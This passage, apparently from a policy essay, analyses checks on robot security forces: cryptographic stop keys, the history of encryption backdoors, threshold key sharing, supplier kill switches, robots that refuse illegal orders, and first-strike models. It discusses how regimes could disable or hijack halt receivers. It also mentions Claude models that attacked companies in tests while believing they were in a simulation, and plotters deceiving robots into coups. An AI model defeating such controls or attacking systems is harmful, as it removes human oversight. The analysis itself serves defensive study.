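Such a key would repair several weaknesses in the argument that shared flaws are a check on tyranny. The judges and members of parliament who held it could respond to a massacre, whereas an accidental flaw may go unused during one. They could use the key more than once, because a signed order doesn't reveal the key that signed it. (Each order would need a date, so that nobody could record it and send it again later.) They could also threaten to use the key without giving the regime's engineers anything to fix.

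That threat might restrain a ruler. In the earlier example, a ruler with robots gained 5 points from crushing a protest and lost only 2 from the added risk. If the holders were likely enough to respond that the loss rose to 10, the ruler would do better to leave the protesters alone.

If the builders secretly included a key to stop the force, it would be a backdoor, which is access deliberately built to bypass a system's normal protection. A law could instead establish the key openly, like a veto, but the engineering would be much the same and could fail in the same ways.

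### A power to stop and a power to command

A stop key should not let its holder choose the robots' targets or replace their software. Engineers could ensure this by giving each robot a small, separate receiver for halt orders that can cut power to the weapons but cannot pass anything to the main computer. The receiver's program could be small enough to verify formally.

Stopping part of a force can decide who commands the country. If a halt order could be limited to one district, someone with the power to issue it might open the way for a coup by stopping the robots around the palace and leaving the rest running. An order that always stops every robot removes that choice, but it also stops those guarding a border or pulling people out of a fire.

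### Thirty years of encryption backdoors

Since the early 1990s, governments have tried to build access to encrypted messages that only authorised officials could use. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each store half of it, so that neither could listen alone. With every call, the chip sent a block of data from which officials could recover the call's key. The receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make encrypted calls that the agencies could not open. There is no public evidence that anyone stole the stored keys. The scheme was weak because users had the device and could defeat the access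 built into it. A regime would also have physical control of its robots, and might keep a stop receiver that passes inspection but doesn't work.

When American and British officials asked for similar access two decades later, Blaze and 14 other security experts responded in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They argued that providing this access would make engineers abandon good practices such as deleting each key after use. It would also add complexity, which tends to create flaws, and stored keys would attract attackers. They added that no one had explained which countries would get access to a product sold worldwide.

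Attackers exploited this kind of built-in access in Athens in 2004 and 2005. The phone company Vodafone Greece used exchanges that contained software for lawful wiretaps, but it had not bought the part that let staff manage and audit them. Intruders were the first to use the software. They secretly switched on the wiretaps and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Attackers might also be the first to use a stop receiver that nobody tests for ten years.

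Some firewalls made by Juniper, an American network equipment company, relied on a random number generator that many cryptographers suspect the US National Security Agency of designing with a backdoor. Whoever had chosen a certain constant in the formula could predict the generator's output. In 2012 intruders altered Juniper's code to use a constant of their own, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic. The company did not announce its discovery of the change until December 2015. A ruler could similarly replace the public key that the robots use to check halt orders. The robots' stop receivers would still work, but they would accept halt orders only from the ruler.

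American phone companies must be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024, US agencies announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of these companies and copied some of the information covered by such orders. A court that held a stop key would need to defend it against foreign intelligence services.

### Britain's order to Apple

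In a British case that is still open, the Home Office (the interior ministry) gave Apple a "technical capability notice" in January 2025, ordering it to keep the ability to read what users store on iCloud. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature creates the encryption keys on users' own devices, so the company has no keys to hand over. According to EFF (2025), a digital rights group, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain instead of building a backdoor. Computer Weekly reported that the order covered all iCloud data, not only data protected by this feature, although the document behind that report rests on "assumed facts".

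The American government objected, and in August 2025 its director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand. The Financial Times then reported a new order, issued that September and apparently limited to British users. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance, confirmed that the British government had given Apple a notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) explains that officials had refused to confirm this for almost two years. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

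No public evidence shows that anyone used the notice to reach data that Apple could not already read. The secrecy matters more for a stop key. Companies that receive such notices are under gagging orders, as Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes. The judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) quotes a letter from two members of the US Congress, who wrote that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the American vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. A regime with similar powers could order a robot maker to weaken the stop receiver, and the key's holders might find out only when they tried to use it.

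An openly established key would be less exposed to this danger. According to Martin, technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that the details of any scheme for access to encrypted messages would probably become public. If a design has to survive publication, its builders may as well publish it from the start and let outsiders look for mistakes.

### How a stop key fails

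Most of these cases concern secrets. A spy can copy messages for years without anyone noticing, and nobody can make a message secret again. A stolen stop key does no harm until the thief uses it. Everyone then sees the robots stop, and the owner can replace the key and restart them. The key is also useful to the thief only in a crisis, whereas access to data is valuable every day. The objection about deleting old keys does not apply, since a halt order has no past messages to protect, but the argument about complexity does, because even a simple receiver is one more thing that can break.

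But a stop key can fail in ways that a backdoor to data cannot. A needless halt leaves people undefended. If robots were a city's only police, nobody would answer calls for help until the machines restarted, and a criminal gang or a hostile neighbouring state might have caused the halt to exploit this. A government would also have less incentive to protect the stop key than its command account, because it could do without the key.

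A government that makes its own robots can also disable the receiver by leaving it out of the next model or sending an update that makes the robots ignore it. If the receiver were a separate chip that updates could not change, somebody would have to open every robot to disconnect it. That would take longer, but a hundred technicians who needed half an hour for each robot could still disconnect the receivers of 10,000 robots in 50 working hours.

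Regular tests would at least reveal the work in progress. If the government has disconnected a share q of the receivers and the holders test n robots chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one that does not stop is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a tenth of the receivers have been disconnected, a test of 30 robots has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The holders would then have to decide quickly whether to stop the whole force, because they might lose the key within days. But if officials called the disconnected receiver a faulty part, stopping the force would make the holders look like the ones attempting a coup.

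### Five holders and three shares

A single holder of the key is easy to bribe, rob or arrest. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key into shares so that any three of five holders can use it and any two learn nothing about it. In a simplified picture, the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, but any two points fit a parabola for every possible height, so two holders together know no more about the key than someone who has none. Newer methods let three holders jointly sign an order without assembling the key in one place, where somebody might copy it.

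Suppose that each holder has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their share to an attacker. The chance that the attacker gets at least three shares is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent

With a single holder it would be 10 per cent. The holders also have to be able to act when needed. The table assumes each has a 70 per cent chance of being free and willing to do so.

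| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that an attacker gets enough | Chance that enough holders can act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 8% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

A single holder would have a 10 per cent chance of losing the key and a 70 per cent chance of being able to act. Requiring three of the five shares improves both odds. Requiring all five would make theft almost impossible, but one frightened judge could then block the order.

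These figures, like the calculations about robots, hold only if the risks are independent. If all five holders keep their shares in the same brand of secure device, one flaw could expose every share. If half of each holder's 10 per cent risk comes from a cause that affects all of them, the chance of losing three shares rises from 0.9 per cent to just over 5 per cent.

Coercion is worse, because a ruler only has to keep the holders from using their shares, not steal them. If the 30 per cent chance that a holder cannot act comes entirely from a single night of arrests that would catch all the holders, the chance that they can stop the force is 70 per cent however many shares the order needs. Holders in different countries would be harder to arrest together, but a foreign holder's government may want the force stopped for reasons unrelated to the people living under that force.

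### Suppliers with access to exported machines

Some exporters already have a power like this over machines they have sold. In March 2025, after the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether it could also switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. "There is no kill switch," the programme's office replied (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Swiss and Belgian authorities also denied knowing of one. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of one either, but argued that the United States could get the same result more slowly by ending its support.

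The aircraft depend on that support for repairs, mission files and spare parts. Sealed electronic parts have to go back to designated facilities for repair. Before each mission, crews load files about enemy air defences through a network that the Americans control, and most other countries must have these files prepared and tested in the United States. Britain asked for its own laboratory, but the Americans refused in 2009. Spare parts are scarce even for customers in good standing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO 2026) found that the share of time F-35s could fly at least one kind of mission fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025.

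A Dutch defence minister, Gijs Tuinman, said in February 2026 that an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, breaking the software locks to install the owner's own updates. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, points out that jailbreaking would not supply spare parts, so the aircraft would soon be grounded anyway.

As a check on a robot regime, withdrawing support has advantages over a stop key, which hackers could steal or an update could delete. But withdrawing support would take weeks or months to stop a force, and a massacre may take only an afternoon. Buyers with enough influence can also avoid some of their dependence on the supplier. Israel negotiated the right to install its own software on its F-35s, do its own major maintenance and operate outside the American network, although it still needs parts from abroad. A supplier has more power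 before delivery. When Turkey bought Russian air-defence missiles, the United States expelled it from the F-35 programme in 2019 and kept the jets Turkey had already paid for.

Suppliers of services can act faster. On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian forces discovered that equipment using Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet, lost its connection above about 160 kilometres an hour, which is too slow for drones that chase Russian attack aircraft. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the American military and ultimately the president decided such limits, but President Trump denied having ordered them, according to Kauffmann (2026), in *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble*. Somebody had remotely disabled part of an ally's force, and the people that force protected could not find out who was responsible.

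Ordinary vehicles best show what an owner can do about such access. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL could not receive updates over the air. The Chinese maker Yutong could reach the battery and power controls of its new bus through a Romanian SIM card, so in theory it could stop the bus, though there is no suggestion that it ever had.

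The test also showed that an owner could easily remove the access. The Yutong bus had only one connection between its critical systems and the outside, so Ruter could cut it, or delay incoming updates and inspect them first. Ruter expects this to become harder as the systems in newer buses grow more integrated. Singapore's public buses take updates only from authorised staff with a physical cable, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reported in November 2026 that a Danish review had found no documented cybersecurity gap specific to Chinese buses. A regime that imported police robots would have strong reasons to block outside access to them, using a firewall like Ruter's or cable-only updates like Singapore's.

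A supplier that can stop a robot can usually also control it in other ways. For an Australian television programme, security researchers used their own pickup truck to simulate how a carmaker could abuse its connection to a vehicle. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) explains that manufacturers can run individual commands on their vehicles and send them new software. The same access to a robot would be enough to capture it. Civilians who counted on a foreign supplier to stop the robots would therefore run the risk that it gave the robots other orders.

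### Machines that refuse

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, the researcher Carl Shulman proposes a different check, in which the automated force itself would refuse illegal orders, as the law already requires human soldiers to do. The force would also have to resist illegal reprogramming, or a plotter whose orders it refused could install software that obeyed them.

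Rival political groups would examine the machines' principles together, test how they worked in practice and approve them, ideally by a large supermajority. Shulman compares this to American election supervision, where both parties have representatives because neither could rely on a referee from the other side. Courts would also need to review violations much faster than they do now.

This kind of check would work inside each robot, so it would not fail if the regime jammed the radio or arrested the judges. It would also be more precise than halting the whole force, because the robots could refuse to fire on a crowd and still answer a call about a burglary.

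The difficulty is deciding what is illegal. Shulman mentions crises in Latin America in which the president and congress each claimed to be in the right, the supreme court backed one or was divided, and the army settled the matter by choosing a side. Robots would have to choose too, and those running the same model would probably all choose the same side. Forethought imagines a country that hurriedly trains military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots then carry out illegal orders that help the head of state seize power. In an established dictatorship the problem is simpler but worse, because the ruler can make a massacre legal by decree.

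Refusal also depends on the machine understanding its situation. The Claude models that attacked real companies during security tests believed, or told themselves, that they were in a simulation. A plotter might get principled robots to join a coup by telling them it is a training exercise. Shulman acknowledges that the scheme requires people to be able to give AI systems reliable motives and to verify that they have done so.

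Resistance to reprogramming creates a further problem because most updates are repairs, and a robot that wrongly judged one illegal would keep its fault. If it also resisted a lawful halt, nobody could stop it. A country could avoid the worst of this by making the robots easy to stop but hard to change. With five holders, for example, a halt might require two shares and a change of principles four. On the figures in the table, an attacker would then have an 8 per cent chance of being able to cause a needless halt, but only a 0.05 per cent chance of being able to rewrite what the robots will refuse to do.

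Both checks have to be in place before anyone controls the force. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but expects some to survive because no single person can remove them, and others because they work well and enough people are convinced they matter. It also argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support strong protections while they do not know who will benefit from a coup. A dictator who already owns the robot factory no longer has that uncertainty, and can order the next 10,000 machines built without a stop receiver or any principles except obedience.

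## Whether identical forces invite a first strike

A flaw that could stop a regime's whole force also interests its foreign rivals. If the same machines defend the borders, a rival with a working exploit could consider a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy or disable an opponent's forces before the opponent can use them. Most theory about such attacks comes from the study of nuclear weapons.

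### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the danger with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may want only to leave, and the householder may be glad to let him. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether such fears could trap two rational opponents through a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial fear grows because each side also fears the other's fear.

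The usual remedy is a force that can survive a first strike. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites Schelling's condition that a balance is stable only if neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. A government with such a force can wait when it gets an ambiguous warning. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called for weapons that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" whenever the warning lights flashed.

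Large numbers of missiles can provide this safety. If each missile has an independent 90 per cent chance of being destroyed in an attack, a country with 100 missiles keeps about ten, and a country with 200 keeps about 20. Schelling, in *The strategy of conflict*, pointed out that fear of surprise attack can therefore reverse the usual case for limiting missile numbers. But extra robots give no such protection against an exploit that works on all of them.

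### A model of striking and waiting

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, reduced the problem to a table in which each of two governments either strikes or waits. To apply it to robot armies, suppose that each government values the possible outcomes as follows:

- peace: 0
- disarming the rival: +5
- an ordinary war: −20
- being disarmed: −50

A first strike disarms the other side with probability s, and otherwise an ordinary war follows. If a government waits, its rival strikes first with probability q. The two choices are then worth:

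- striking: 5s − 20(1 − s)
- waiting: −q × [50s + 20(1 − s)]

With s = 0.6, striking is worth −5 and waiting is worth −38q, so striking is better once q exceeds 5/38, or about 13 per cent. With s = 0.1, striking is worth −17.5 and waiting is worth −23q, so the threshold is 76 per cent. Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk".

| Chance that a strike works | Value of striking | Strike if the rival's chance of striking exceeds |
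|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −17.5 | 76% |
| 0.3 | −12.5 | 43% |
| 0.6 | −5 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% |

At s = 0.6 both governments prefer peace to a strike of their own, yet they could still end up at war. Suppose one sees a 5 per cent chance that its rival is reckless and will attack regardless, and a 10 per cent chance that the rival, if not reckless, will attack out of fear. The total chance of an attack is then 14.5 per cent, which is enough to make striking the better choice. At s = 0.1 the same suspicion would be far too small to lead it to strike.

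Varied software lowers s. If an army has four fleets with nothing in common, and an attacker's exploit for each has a 0.6 chance of working, the chance that all four work is about 0.13, which raises the threshold to 70 per cent. The political scientist Schneider (2026) makes the same argument about nuclear forces in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, and also warns about shared chips and navigation systems.

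Ellsberg used the table to criticise a plan to put American missiles in exposed positions in Europe. They could do great damage if the United States fired first, but a Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy them. They would therefore have made waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union without adding much to the damage it would suffer if it attacked. An army of identical robots would have the same fault if it could overrun a neighbour in a day but one exploit could stop it.

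The model gives governments no third option, such as patching the robots, telephoning the rival or calling up human soldiers. It assumes that a strike works completely or not at all, that both sides know s, and that whoever chooses to strike hits first. It covers a single decision, although real governments can decide again each day. It counts civilian deaths only as far as rulers care about them. The result also depends on the invented values. If disarming the rival were worth +15 instead of +5, striking would beat peace at s = 0.6 even for a government that did not fear attack. Ellsberg said such a table could at most help people ask useful questions.

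### Secrecy, patches and false alarms

A government that holds an exploit must also consider that its rival may patch the flaw at any time. Suppose it thinks war may come in a year. Striking today is worth −5, as in the model with s = 0.6. If it waits and war comes, it can still open with the exploit if the flaw has survived. If not, it faces an ordinary war worth −20. With a mean exploit life of 6.9 years, striking today is better only if the chance of war is above about 71 per cent. With a mean life of six months, the threshold falls to 28 per cent. Fast patching makes a force harder to attack in the long run, but it gives a rival who already has an exploit a reason to strike sooner.

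Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because states can display their weapons without weakening them. A state that reveals a cyber weapon helps its target defend against it, so such weapons are better for fighting than for threatening. Suppose two states dispute a province, and one has secretly found a way to stop the other's robots. It refuses to compromise because it expects to win. The other refuses because it believes its army is intact. They might settle if both knew the robots could be stopped, but revealing the method would destroy the advantage.

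For this reason, Gartzke and Lindsay consider an undetected intrusion more dangerous than one the victim notices. Most earlier work had stressed the risk that a government would discover its weapons were vulnerable and use them before it lost them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but suggest that a government that learns it is weaker than it thought might make concessions instead.

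Neither side can be sure how vulnerable its own robots are, because testing can miss flaws. Schneider writes that such uncertainty can make a government complacent or anxious. If two rivals bought robots from the same maker, a government that found a flaw in its rival's army would have found the same flaw in its own. It could patch its own robots and risk revealing the flaw to its rival, or leave them exposed and hope to strike first.

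An accident could look like an attack. Suppose that in any week there is a 1 per cent chance that a bad update stops the whole army, and that an enemy exploit would have a 60 per cent chance of stopping it. In a calm week, when the chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent, a stoppage has about a 6 per cent chance of being hostile. That rises to 76 per cent in a crisis week, when the chance of an attack is 5 per cent. Before engineers had finished examining the robots, commanders would have to decide what to do with any remaining missiles. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that AI could help attackers hide who they are, and that nobody knows which acts against AI systems a state would treat as grounds for war.

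Horowitz and colleagues expect the speed of machines to increase these pressures. A government that fears losing within minutes might put its weapons on higher alert, let junior commanders fire without asking permission, or adopt a policy of attacking first. But they note that automated analysis of sensor data could give leaders more time and reassure them that no attack is coming.

### Sabotage as deterrence

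A rival could also attack before the robot army exists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one country dominance. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The measures they describe escalate from spying to secret interference with training, open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres. A single project that designed the models for a government's whole army would be an obvious target.

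Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because no state would start a bid for dominance that it expected others to wreck. They say each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the secrecy of exploits. A government can announce that it is willing to hack a data centre, but if it proves that it has a way in, it risks losing that access. Missiles are a more visible threat, but using them is much closer to war.

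How likely such attacks are depends on what rivals believe AI will make possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) with a nuclear standoff. In a nuclear standoff, the prize has to exceed this value before an unprovoked strike is worthwhile:

V = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of launching it. The larger D is, the larger the prize must be to justify a strike. Under the model's assumptions about the race to AGI, the winner becomes so dominant that the loser cannot retaliate, so this restraint disappears.

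The political scientist James Fearon disputes that assumption in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear state. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that a leader who wrongly believed a rival was about to gain this ability might attack anyway.

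A government could instead try to reassure its rivals, but Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* why this is difficult. A country that would suffer for breaking a promise today may expect to suffer little for it once it has overwhelming power, and its leaders or their aims may change. They think modest reassurance could still help, because rivals are unsure whether such power is possible and whether anyone would use it against them. Estimates of the risk of preventive war vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely, and Burdette and colleagues among those who think it least likely.

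### Why an attacker might hold back

Fearon argues that a disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right without a real rehearsal, and that simulations may give misleading odds. The defender can add to this uncertainty with decoys, random choices and computers with no outside connection. Lindsay (2019) writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command systems and secretly controlling them "cannot be overstated".

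Past behaviour is also fairly reassuring. Schneider reviews studies of real cyber operations, war games and surveys, and finds that cyber operations have not been associated with more violent crises and have sometimes calmed them. But none of those operations stopped a whole army. War games also suggest that having an exploit can make players overconfident, which is especially dangerous when the exploit threatens an opponent's ability to retaliate.

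Even a perfect exploit against the robots might leave nuclear weapons, piloted aircraft or human brigades untouched. Suppose that any strike on the robot army carries a 5 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation, which the attacker values at −1,000. At s = 0.6, this lowers the value of striking from −5 to −55. Waiting is worth at least −38, even if the rival is certain to attack, so waiting is always better. Horowitz and colleagues likewise think that a small chance of one nuclear weapon surviving could deter an attack.

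A reserve protects the country only if it is separate from the robot forces. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a nuclear-armed regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can control them. A ruler who bought robot police for the same reason might therefore automate the reserve too, exposing it to the same kind of flaw. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could also attack nuclear command systems very quickly. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) advise the American military to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which lets junior commanders act on their own judgement. Mass would help protect a robot army against a shared flaw only if the machines differed.

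Disabling an army might also kill far fewer people than fighting it. Disabling 10,000 robots in their depots would kill no soldiers, whereas bombing 10,000 conscripts would kill many. But leaders might attack more readily if they expected few deaths. If each strike killed a tenth as many people as an ordinary war, strikes would save lives overall only if they were less than ten times as frequent as those wars.

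The saving may also be brief. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, an opponent blinded by a cyberattack would eventually recover and rush to restore its weapons. Fearon agrees that the effects of disabling command systems are temporary, so an attacker who wanted to disarm a nuclear state for good would have to follow up with physical attacks or overthrow the government. A foreign state that had stopped a robot army would have a similar reason to bomb the depots before engineers could restart the machines.

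### When the target is a police force

Police robots don't threaten other countries, so a foreign state gains less by stopping them than by stopping an army. If both run the same firmware, the foreign state even has a reason to leave the police robots alone. Once an exploit has been used, the target can usually find and fix the flaw. A government expecting war would therefore probably save the exploit for the army instead of using it to help protesters.

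If a foreign state did strike, the ruler might see it as an attempt at overthrow. Fearon suggests that North Korea's Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than foreign governments care about removing him, and might launch missiles if he thought he was losing power. A ruler who depends on robot police could fear losing them as much as losing a war, and so could respond with a nuclear threat even to an attack that hurt nobody.

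Civilians would also be close to any bombing that followed. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build AI data centres far from cities so that an attack would not endanger the population. A police force cannot do this, because its machines and many of its depots must be near the people it polices. Human guards might then shoot at crowds, and the regime could treat anyone who had celebrated as a foreign agent.

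Even if no attack came, fear of one would give the ruler another reason to leave out the remote halt command and let the robots work without contact. A faulty update would then endanger civilians for longer.

Dissidents who stopped the robots without outside help could also start an international crisis, because a regime on bad terms with a neighbour might blame that neighbour and prepare to retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues describe a deliberate version, "catalytic" escalation, in which a third party hacks one state's weapons and uses them to attack another. A group that captured police robots near a border could do the same by sending them across it.
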